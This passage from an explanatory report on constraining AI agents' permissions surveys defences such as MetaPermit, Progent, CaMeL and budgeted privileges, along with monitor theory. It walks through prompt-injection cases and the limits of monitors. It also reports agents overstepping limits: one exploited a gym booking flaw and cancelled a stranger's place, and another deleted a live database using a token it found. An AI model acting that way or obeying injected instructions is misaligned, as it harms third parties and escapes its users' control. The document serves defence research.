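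M(U, V) = {(a, b) ∈ W(U) × R(V) : node(a) = node(b)}

Here node(a) is the resource that permission *a* covers, so the condition means that U can write to a resource that V can read. For example, an email agent might save notes in a supplier's file, and a payment agent might read the file before paying the supplier. The email agent has no access to the bank, but its notes could change where the money goes.

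The map also includes agents that communicate directly. It leaves out links whose potential impact is below a threshold the company sets. Parisel then counts the permissions of every agent that U can reach as part of U's effective autonomy.

This work shows that analysis done in advance can catch some dangerous combinations. Meta's Rule of Two also restricts a combination without listing every sequence of actions that might produce it. However, Parisel's map shows only possible influence, and the paper demonstrates it on an illustrative company. If most of a real company's agents shared one document store, the map might connect nearly all of them, and somebody would still have to decide which links to cut.

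### Rules that miss the meaning of an action

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who asks her agent to refund Bob a $1,500 overpayment. While checking her transactions, the agent finds one from an attacker, Eve, with a note that impersonates Alice and tells the agent to send Eve $1,500. Both transfers would use the same tool for the same amount, so a rule that simply allows or blocks the tool treats them alike. According to the paper, telling them apart would take a separate rule for every legitimate payee.

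A slightly better fixed rule could allow refunds only to people who have paid Alice, and only up to the amount they paid, which would stop the transfer unless Eve had sent at least $1,500. But the software can apply this rule only if it has a way to identify the transfer as a refund. If the payment tool receives only a payee and an amount, the same request could be a refund, a loan or a gift.

Rules about commands can also miss other ways of doing the same kind of damage. Blocking `rm`, the usual Linux command for deleting files, doesn't stop the agent from writing a short Python program that deletes them. At PocketOS, the rule against destructive git commands arguably didn't cover a command to Railway, even though that command destroyed far more. Rules about clicks are even worse because they can refer only to coordinates, not to what a click does.

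An author can avoid these gaps by writing the rule in terms of its purpose, such as "never destroy customers' data". But software can't apply that rule until someone specifies which operations destroy data. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that a policy written at too high a level may contain nothing that software can enforce.

The best place for a rule is often the system that carries out the action. When Railway receives a request to delete a volume, it can determine what the request will do, regardless of whether it came from a Python program, a script or a person at a keyboard, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the volume deleted.

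### Decisions that go stale

A permission can also stop being appropriate between the time someone grants it and the time the agent uses it. In the six agencies' customer-support scenario, an agent sorts incoming tickets and uses internal tools to look up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts.

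An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on authorisation decisions stored at start-up, so it can call sensitive account functions that should need a new check for each request. Because the organisation has separated its agents poorly, the attacker can also reach the agents that handle billing and refunds, access data without permission and manipulate payments.

The stored decisions are only one of several faults in this invented case, and they have a well-established remedy. A company can write a rule once and have software apply it to every request. For example, a rule might allow a refund only while the customer has an open ticket. Once the ticket closes, the software refuses the refund without anyone having to change the rule.

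A new check helps only if it covers something that could have changed. In the support scenario, the compromised component may still have valid permission, so checking permission alone could give the same result as at start-up. Checking the customer's ticket is more useful, but requires current information from the ticket system, which may itself be out of date.

An agent's permissions can become outdated within a single task, because the agent may read an untrusted email, receive a new tool from an MCP server, or move from reading records to making a payment. Scripts that run for months can also rely on outdated decisions, but less can change within a single task.

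### Two limits from computer science

Two theoretical results, both older than language models, show what no set of rules can do in general. Neither is specific to agents.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm can work out who might eventually gain access to what. They represented permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might access. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Commands test the table and change it, as in this example adapted to the invoice agent:

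```
command share_contract(agent, colleague, contract)
  if the agent has "own" for the contract
  then give the colleague "read" for the contract
```

Other commands can remove rights, or create and destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Leaks can be harmless, since people share files on purpose, so asking whether a right can leak is useful only for rights the owner wants to control.

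The researchers proved that no algorithm can decide, for every permission system and every starting table, whether a given right could leak. They showed how to build a permission system that imitates any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computation a computer can. The table's rows represent the cells of the machine's memory tape, rights represent the symbols written there, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always predict whether a Turing machine will reach that state, so no algorithm can always predict the leak.

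It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe, and Harrison and colleagues warned readers not to conclude otherwise. They gave an algorithm for checking safety in systems where each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems unrealistic. In these systems, a single command can't both create a file and record who owns it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, including one in a proof about these restricted systems.

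More useful restrictions may exist. Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in the same year for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter on computer security. Real computers also have finite storage, so an algorithm could in principle try every possible table, but Harrison and colleagues showed that this probably takes impractically long in the worst case, even if no command can create anything.

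The theorem already assumes that commands can come in any order, so agents don't strengthen it. That assumption is too pessimistic for a script, because a reviewer can read the code and rule out sequences it never issues, but it is much closer to the truth for an agent. When an agent starts a sub-agent and gives it a token, it also adds a row to the table and fills in some of its cells, and the general problem is hard because commands can do this.

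A company can avoid the difficulty by giving the agent no way to grant rights or create accounts. The agent then can't leak a right by its own actions. It could still copy a confidential contract into an email, which exposes the contents without changing anyone's rights.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines monitors, the kind of software that might stop that email. A monitor watches a program's steps and halts the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls are monitors, and so is software that checks an agent's tool calls. A monitor can base its decision on what the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

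Write P̂(σ) for the statement that a run σ is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy meets these conditions:

- **Separate runs:** It is possible to judge each run without comparing it with others.
- **No later repair:** If a run has become unacceptable, nothing that follows makes it acceptable. For a finite run τ and any continuation σ, ¬P̂(τ) implies ¬P̂(τσ).
- **A visible violation:** Every unacceptable run becomes unacceptable at some definite step. If ¬P̂(σ), there is a number *i* such that the first *i* steps already violate the policy.

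Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Here is how some policies for the invoice agent compare:

| Policy | Can a monitor enforce it exactly? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never call the payment tool | Yes | The attempted call is the violation |
| Send nothing after opening a contract | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has opened one |
| Match every payment with a ledger entry, before or after | No | An entry that is missing now may appear later |
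| Answer the clerk eventually | No | No finite delay proves that an answer will never come |
| Reveal nothing about the company's secret price limit | No | It depends on what the agent would have written if the limit had been different |

The last policy concerns information flow. Suppose the agent emails the supplier an offer of £45 a chair. The offer reveals something about the secret limit only if the agent would have offered less under a lower limit, and nobody can tell that from one email.

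When a monitor can't enforce a policy, a company can often replace it with a stricter one that the monitor can enforce. Requiring the ledger entry before the payment solves the matching problem. Forbidding all messages after the agent opens a contract prevents it from sending the contract's contents. Schneider's first example is a very similar rule that forbids sending after reading a file. But the invoice agent opened the contract at step 3 and emailed the supplier at step 5 to request the £500 credit note, so the rule against messages would have blocked that request.

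The stricter rule also depends on a complete list of the ways an agent can send information. Schneider warns that some of them may be buried deep in the system. An agent can send information through an email, a search query, a comment on a public page, or the address of a website it visits. Tools added during the task may give it more ways.

Researchers later proved that monitors can enforce more policies if they can hold back or insert actions as well as halt the program. For instance, such a monitor could delay a payment until the matching ledger entry arrives.

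These limits also apply to monitors for scripts, but a company can combine a monitor with checks made before the script runs, which Schneider's analysis leaves out. For example, it can prove that every path through the payment script's code records a payment. A company has much less to examine beforehand with an agent, so it has to rely more on the monitor. Even if the monitor halts the agent at the right moment, the company still needs an explanation for the £500.

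### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI agent had broken into a gym's booking system. Its user, Andrew, who works in AI, was experimenting with the open-source agent program OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), he asked the agent to book him into a morning class, and it used a flaw in the software to book a place months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow.

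Andrew was also fourth on a waiting list. The agent discovered that the system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list. It told Andrew he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it said it couldn't put the person back.

Reports differ on what Andrew asked the agent. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to move him up the list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he only asked whether he could move up. If the second account is right, the agent treated a question as an instruction. In both accounts, he hadn't approved removing anyone.

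The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective but in a way that conflicts with what the user intended. The six agencies' guidance had given the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

The public evidence comes from Andrew and from the agent's own messages. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had answered requests for comment when Engadget reported the story. The account is still plausible because the agent needed only an ordinary flaw.

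The gym had a rule about booking ahead. IBTimes UK reports that the website showed members the limits but the system underneath didn't enforce them. Most people using the website would have accepted the limits, but the agent found a way past them.

Two fixed rules in the booking system would have prevented all of this, one refusing bookings beyond the permitted date and the other letting members cancel only their own reservations. Both were good practice long before agents existed, so the case is better evidence that rules were missing than that rules can't solve the problem. The agent made it more likely that someone would find the gap without looking for it. The Directorate therefore advises online services to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly and at scale, and advises users to have a person review an agent's actions, especially those that may affect others.

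Criminal law can have a similar gap. IBTimes UK describes three Australian offences that cover this kind of conduct. Each requires proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew had asked about a gym class, and no charges have been reported.

A more serious case came to light in July. OpenAI models being tested on their cyber capabilities accessed Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Axios describes the same pattern in dozens of AI breaches, in which people set the objective and agents improvised a way to reach it.

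### Where absolute prohibitions hold

Someone could fairly object that a company doesn't need to foresee everything an agent might do, because it can forbid the few things the agent must never do and let it choose among the rest.

Banning an action in advance works well if none of the agent's tasks ever requires it, because the ban never has to change. A ban on a specific operation is also a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it exactly. Schneider shows that several monitors together enforce all their policies, so a company can add a ban without weakening the others.

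The ban has to cover every route to the action, and software has to be able to recognise a violation:

| Prohibition | What the software must know | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Never cancel another member's booking | Who is asking, and who made the booking | Well, if the booking system checks |
| Never delete the live database | The operation and its target | Well, if every kind of deletion passes the same check |
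| Never change a supplier's bank details | The operation | Well, but a person has to make every genuine change |
| Never send confidential information to a supplier | What is confidential, and what the message reveals | Poorly, unless the company also blocks many harmless messages |
| Never pay more than the company owes | The contract, the order and the delivery record | Only as well as the software can work out the debt |

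The ban on deleting the live database would have saved PocketOS a great deal of trouble if Railway had enforced it for the agent's token. Enforcement would have worked even though the token was valid and the agent ignored its written instructions. PocketOS might occasionally need to delete a live volume, but a person could do that with a separate login.

To write rules for the last two prohibitions in the table, the company would first have to settle the difficult question. Payments of £4,300 and £4,800 go to the same supplier through the same tool, and only the contract and the dates show which is correct. The company could forbid the agent from paying more than the order total, which would prevent an overpayment here. But if the supplier had announced the price rise on 2 May instead of 2 June, the new price would have applied from 1 July, a week before the order, and the company would have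 owed the full £4,800. The rule would then have blocked the correct payment, and the invoice would have gone back to the clerk's queue.

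## Permissions and policies set during the task

The company can set the agent's permissions after the clerk assigns the task, when it is clear which order and supplier the task concerns, instead of writing one limit for every invoice. But someone still has to choose the permissions without letting hostile text influence the choice. Researchers have divided this work among people, language models and ordinary code in several ways.

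### Permissions over a tree of resources

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) normally leaves the choice of permissions to the user and concentrates on enforcing it. In this system, a permission pairs an action with a place in a tree of resources. A calendar's tree runs from years to months to days, so permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` lets the agent see every day in June 2026 but not change them. The company could arrange its records by supplier and then by order, and let the agent read everything under one supplier.

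The software intercepts each tool call. A function that the application's developer has written works out which resources the call needs, and the software subtracts the permissions the user has granted for that action:

R₀ = what the call needs

Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ − Hᵢ

Here Hᵢ is the i-th permission the agent holds, and the call goes ahead only if nothing remains at the end. Suppose the agent asks for all events from 1 January to 15 February but is allowed to read only January's events. The first half of February remains, so the software refuses the call and shows the user what is missing.

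The same permissions apply when the agent works through a browser. A configuration file links parts of a web page to resources, so a rule can refer to a "Save" button by what it does rather than by its coordinates. The software covers the forbidden parts of the page before the agent sees it.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this on a task involving Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could book a particular flight only after the user allowed that booking, and it still could not read the credit card. These case studies show that the enforcement works, but they include no figures for how often tasks are completed, attacks are blocked or users would have to step in.

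The researchers consider maintaining the mappings the main practical problem. They wrote one for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the page could break it, and any part of a page that the mapping doesn't cover stays visible. Permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to move one meeting could later delete another on the same day. Permissions also can't depend on an amount, so the company would have to treat small and large payments as separate resources to apply its £1,000 rule.

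Users who don't want to choose permissions can have a language model infer them. In one mode, called YOLO, the system also grants these permissions without asking the user. The researchers say this mode provides no security beyond a log, since hostile text could mislead the model that grants permissions.

### Policies that a model drafts

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write the policy, but restricts how the policy can change. The policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as one that allows a message only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary code checks every tool call and refuses any that no rule allows. The model drafts the first version of the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. Later, the model can propose changes based on what the tools return.

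A solver, which is a program that can prove logical statements, compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows nothing new. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email:

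| What the agent has just read | Change the model might propose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service | Allow reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting there | Expansion, so it needs approval |
| The user's Slack name | Allow posts only to that name | Narrowing, so it takes effect |
| An attacker's email, which says to forward the inbox | Allow sending email | Expansion, so it needs approval |

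Alice's list and the attacker's email arrive the same way, and each leads to a request for more access. The solver can't determine which request the user wants, but it prevents either from taking effect unnoticed.

The published results are now mostly of historical interest, because the main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The method reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injected instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as many tasks as before, and only 6% of policy changes expanded the agent's permissions. The method requires one model call to draft the first policy and one or two more after each tool call.

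In those tests, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the approval step blocked nothing. The improvement came from how well the model drafted the rules. With no later changes, the first draft reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review of the first draft and every expansion reduced it to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so they would not have met that standard.

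A change that only removes permissions can also do harm. Suppose the invoice agent may pay any account, and a fraudulent email about new bank details leads the model to restrict payments to the fraudster's account. The new policy allows less than the old one, so it takes effect without approval. Shi and colleagues left out two similar AgentDojo attacks, which steer the agent towards a different hotel, because a person could not have spotted them either. Their policies also don't cover clicks on a screen or false statements in the agent's report to the clerk.

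### Plans written as code

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model writes a plan based only on the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter, the program that runs the plan, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call. A plan for the invoice might look like this:

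```python
order    = get_order("PO-2217")
emails   = search_email(order.supplier, "price")
notice   = quarantined_model(emails, "What is the new price, and from when?")
contract = get_contract(order.supplier)
amount   = work_out_debt(order, notice, contract)
amend_ledger("INV-881", approve=amount)
```

Malicious text in an email can change the value of `notice`, but it cannot add a line to the program. The interpreter also records that `notice` came from outside the company. This would help with the fraudulent bank details, because a policy could require every account number to come from the supplier database. The interpreter would then refuse an account number from an email, however genuine the email looked.

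The amount would be harder to protect this way. The agent needs the supplier's email to work out whether the price rise applies, so a policy that rejected any amount based on an email would block correct amounts as well as false ones.

Christodorescu and colleagues call this approach "solution as code" and see an advantage in being able to analyse the program before anything runs. They group CaMeL with FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues built on the same idea and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, and uses the labels to control where the data can go. Someone has to label the data sources beforehand.

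The privileged model in effect writes a script for one task, so the plan can fail the way scripts do. If the email turns out to be about broken chairs, no line in this plan checks the returns records. The model could have written a branch for that only if it had anticipated the problem.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that features such as dynamic typing make such programs hard to analyse before they run. It recommends a small special-purpose language with simple conditions and loops that are guaranteed to end.

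According to Ma and colleagues, the original CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks in 2025 with almost no successful attacks, and its models had to process about 2.8 times as much text. The same researchers tested it again in 2026 to compare it with their own system.

### Fixed rules over a model's answers

Their system is MetaPermit, which they designed for cases like Alice's refund to Bob, where an attacker, Eve, leaves a note asking for the same sum. Before each tool call, a language model answers five questions:

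| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, not at all |
| Does the request justify the details of the call? | Yes, no |

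Ordinary code then applies a fixed list of rules to the answers. The rules allow only eight of the 96 possible combinations, so a reviewer can check every case. For the transfer to Eve, the model should answer that the tool suits the goal but nothing in Alice's request justifies the recipient. The software blocks the call and returns the reason, and the agent can then pay Bob.

Explaining a refusal is useful in itself. In 70 cases that involved refusals, agents completed 60% of tasks when they received a full reason and 50% when the call failed silently.

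Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, which includes instructions from other people that the agent may need to follow. The researchers ran 7,545 attack cases on each of two open models, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3-235B. For comparison, they ran CaMeL and IPIGuard. IPIGuard has a model draw up a graph of tool calls in advance and keeps the agent within that graph.

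| Defence | MiniMax: tasks completed | MiniMax: attacks succeeded | Qwen: tasks completed | Qwen: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 2.85% | 62.4% | 26.49% |
| CaMeL | 25.8% | 0.27% | 42.2% | 0.46% |
| IPIGuard | 30.3% | 0.91% | 42.0% | 3.14% |
| MetaPermit | 53.9% | 0.08% | 50.1% | 0.00% |

The 0.08% comes from six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's reasoning, as the model rejected the instruction. None of the attacks on MetaPermit led to a harmful tool call.

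An agent can have a low attack rate simply because it did very little. CaMeL completed none of the *AgentDyn* tasks with either model. With MiniMax, it typically retrieved some information and stopped, and 4,706 of the 5,581 safe but unsuccessful runs contained at most two tool calls. CaMeL needs a model that reliably writes complete programs, so the result may reflect MiniMax's limitations as much as CaMeL's.

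MetaPermit also had some advantages in this comparison, because its designers derived the five questions from AgentDojo's tasks and ran the competing systems themselves. Even so, it failed most of the open-ended tasks. With Qwen, it completed 9% to 19% of attacked tasks in the three parts of *AgentDyn*, compared with 45% to 69% for the undefended agent.

The researchers also tried to manipulate the model's answers directly by giving it 95 malicious calls with hostile text that revealed the five questions and the rule for permission. The text changed the answer about risk in 16.8% of cases, but the rules still blocked every call.

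In principle, the first two answers depend only on the user's request, so retrieved text can't affect them. In this test, they changed in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Some of these changes could be random, but a single model call answers all five questions with earlier tool results in its context, so the first two answers are less isolated from retrieved text than the design implies.

MetaPermit usually needs an extra model call for every tool call the agent proposes. Ma and colleagues give no figures for the added time or expense, and they plan to reduce both with smaller specialised models.

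### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a system for giving agents temporary extra access. They have not evaluated it. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can request more, within limits its owner has set. Each extra permission expires after a set time and draws on a budget that refills gradually. More dangerous access uses more of the budget. The program that issues credentials tracks the budget and withdraws all the extra access if the budget runs out.

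How long an agent can keep a permission depends partly on the type of access. In the researchers' illustration, read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administrator access 9. A permission lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, so the agent can keep read access for an hour, write access for 20 minutes and administrator access for just under seven minutes.

The cost also depends on how close the agent is to breaking Meta's Rule of Two. If the session has acquired *k* of the three risky properties (untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change or send something), the multiplier is

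s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

This gives 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. With three, the multiplier would be infinite, and the software refuses the request whatever the budget. The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

where *w* is the weight of each extra permission and *h* is a factor of at least 1 that rises when the agent makes repeated requests. If the invoice agent begins with no risky properties, and we ignore *h*, its costs would be:

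| Request | Total weight | Risky properties | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's emails | 1 | Untrusted input | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Also read the contract | 2 | Untrusted input, sensitive data | 3 | 6 |
| Also amend the ledger | – | All three | – | Refused |

Opening the contract would quadruple the total, because the higher multiplier applies to everything the agent already holds. The agent can't avoid the refusal by giving up its access to the emails, because their text is still in its context. The properties continue to apply to the session until the software discards that context.

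Parkinson and colleagues give a longer example in which a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. To fix a failing build, the agent reads the code for six minutes, then holds write access for another six and gives up both permissions. This uses 93 units. Asking for both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 240.

In another task, a hostile comment tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, and the cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. Its budget is too small for a ninth. The software combines that request and the next 21 into a single question for the owner, who can see that an agent assigned to summarise public comments is requesting 22 private repositories. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access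 to all eight. The software refuses to let the agent publish the code, whatever its budget, because publishing would require the third risky property.

These numbers come from a short simulation with parameters that the researchers picked for illustration. The budget does provide a firm limit. Over any period of *t* minutes,

extra access × time ≤ starting budget + 5t + any top-ups from the owner

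With a full budget and no top-ups, the agent could accumulate at most 900 units in an hour, the equivalent of reading 15 extra repositories for the whole hour. But it can copy a repository in seconds, so the budget limits its exposure to private data but doesn't prevent a leak.

Nobody has tested whether agents would choose lower-priced access if they could see the prices. In the earlier experiment, privilege labels made agents less likely to escalate early, which is mildly encouraging, but many still escalated later. The budget and the refusals would work even if the model ignored the prices, but only if every route to a system went through the program that issues credentials. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, found its token in an unrelated file, so a budget would not have applied to it.

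The rule against combining all three properties would also stop the invoice agent from finishing its job. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve an exception each time, or that a trusted process pass cleaned data to a new session. The invoice agent would need exceptions so often that the clerk might stop reading the requests.

### Fixed policies compared with model-made decisions

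All of these systems have ordinary code enforce the final decision. They differ in how much a language model contributes to it:

| System | What a model decides | What ordinary code decides |
|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Nothing, unless the user wants help choosing permissions | Whether the permissions cover the call |
| Progent | Which rules to propose | Whether the call fits the rules, and whether a change adds access |
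| CaMeL | The plan, and what untrusted text says | Whether the policy allows each call, given where its data came from |
| MetaPermit | The answers to five questions | Whether those answers permit the call |
| Elastic least privilege | Which access to request | The price, the expiry time and any refusal |

A fixed policy always gives the same result for the same input, and hostile text can't create an exception to it. SEAGENT, by Ji and colleagues, labels every agent, tool and database in advance and applies fixed rules to the paths between them. In their tests, it stopped every attack, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. In tests with several agents, the models also processed over 38% less text with SEAGENT.

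SEAGENT's design assumes that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it. The agents in the PocketOS and gym cases did so without an attacker. Fixed rules could still have stopped them, but only if someone had written rules for those actions.

Fixed policies do worse when the work departs from what their authors expected, because they either block a useful action or allow a harmful one. Benchmarks with predictable tasks can hide this weakness. *AgentDyn* tested several defences for GPT-4o. Most kept task completion above 50% on AgentDojo, but all of them fell sharply below the undefended agent on its open-ended tasks, most because they blocked too much.

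A model can interpret a request that nobody foresaw, but it may interpret the same request differently the next time. Ma and colleagues put 50 authorisation decisions to MiniMax 20 times each. When the model answered yes or no directly, it gave the same verdict all 20 times for 32% of the decisions. MetaPermit, which applies fixed rules to five answers from the model, did so for 42%. Its verdicts still varied because the model gave the same five answers every time in only 6% of cases.

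Attackers can also target the model that makes the decision. Ji and colleagues cite research in which an injected instruction compromised both the defending model and the agent.

Asking a model narrow questions seems to work better than asking it whether to allow each call. In matched samples, agents using Qwen completed 29.3% of tasks under MetaPermit, which asks the narrow questions, and 12.8% when the same model decided directly. With MiniMax, the difference was smaller, at 45.7% and 42.0%. Successful attacks were rare in all four cases.

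Progent lets a company combine fixed rules with rules that the model drafts, and the model's rules can't permit anything the fixed ones forbid. The company could forbid payments to accounts that aren't in the supplier database and let the model set access to the emails and contracts needed for each invoice. A bad draft might then expose a contract, but it couldn't allow a payment to an account outside the database.

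### Agents that propose and scripts that execute

The company could also have the agent investigate and a script make the payment. The agent would submit a form with the invoice number, the amount it believes the company owes and the records it relied on. The script would check the form before paying. CaMeL and FIDES apply a version of this idea by having a model write the plan and conventional software run it.

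Christodorescu and colleagues favour putting a layer like this between the model's decision and the action, because software can examine a structured plan more easily than it can examine a model's reasoning. They say its main weakness is that it depends on tools with a clear meaning, so it suits an agent that submits forms better than one that clicks on a screen.

The method works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. The script can multiply 100 chairs by £43 and confirm that the agent used the order's price. But if the agent misreads the contract and reports that the new price already applied, the script can catch the mistake only if its programmer included rules for interpreting notice periods. Otherwise it has to accept the agent's reading or send the invoice back to the clerk.

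### Reversible actions

Another approach is to assume that agents will make mistakes and ensure that those mistakes can be undone. Railway did this when it gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. For the accounts office, the bank could hold each payment until the next morning, and the ledger could save the agent's changes as drafts.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a more general version by Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, called the Irreversibility Budget. It measures each action by the loss that would remain after recovery and limits the total loss within a given period. Changing a draft would use almost none of the budget, while sending a confidential contract to a supplier would use a lot of it.

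The main objection is that some of the most serious actions cannot be undone, such as disclosing private information or, in the gym case, cancelling a stranger's place.

A delay is also useful only if somebody notices the error before the delay ends. PocketOS would have noticed a missing database within minutes. But if the agent approves a £4,800 payment because of a wrong delivery record, its report will look normal, and the payment will probably leave the bank the next morning as planned.

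### Relying on the model's training

Some developers put more trust in the model itself. Ma and colleagues note that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code combine broad permission rules with a model's judgement of individual actions. Sizhe Chen and colleagues went further and trained a model, Meta SecAlign, to resist injected instructions.

The argument for relying on a model's judgement is that good judgement can apply to any task without someone writing rules for it. In tests of Progent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o. Attacks succeed even less often against newer models. In *AgentDyn*, Meta SecAlign also kept more of its usefulness than the other defences, completing 53.4% of the open-ended tasks, compared with about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo.

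Christodorescu and colleagues object that training gives only statistical assurance. They accept that training is worth doing, but also want fixed controls around the model.

Ji and colleagues got past SecAlign's training in a simulated smart home by combining the owner's request to read guests' messages with a guest's demand to open the front door. The attack worked well enough to be practical. This was a hard test for SecAlign because the model received both people's instructions joined together and had to work out who was entitled to what. Software that kept the guest's request separate could have refused it without relying on the model's judgement.

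The industry's own advice includes measures beyond training. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that developers still have work to do against prompt injection, and that organisations deploying agents can use sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring.

### Keeping agents to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies take the most cautious position, advising organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their reasons include that security tools and standards are immature, and that rules made for people are difficult to apply to autonomous software. For repetitive work, they suggest first considering other solutions and whether the organisation needs the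 process at all.

This would prevent much of the harm described so far without requiring anyone to solve the problem of setting permissions during a task. But it would also rule out many of the jobs for which agents are most useful. A script can already handle repetitive, well-defined work, and the clerk turned to an agent because the script couldn't explain the £500. The agencies report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations have already gone beyond the advice.

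It can also be hard to recognise a low-risk task in advance. Booking a gym class and summarising the open issues in a GitHub repository both sound harmless, but the risk came from what else the agent could do with its access. An organisation that follows the advice therefore has to assess the agent's permissions as well as its task.

The company might limit the agent to the order and the delivery record when it checks the invoice. The agent could then report that all 100 chairs had arrived and that the supplier had charged £5 more per chair than the price on the order. The clerk would still have to search the emails and read the contract to find out whether the company owed the extra £500.
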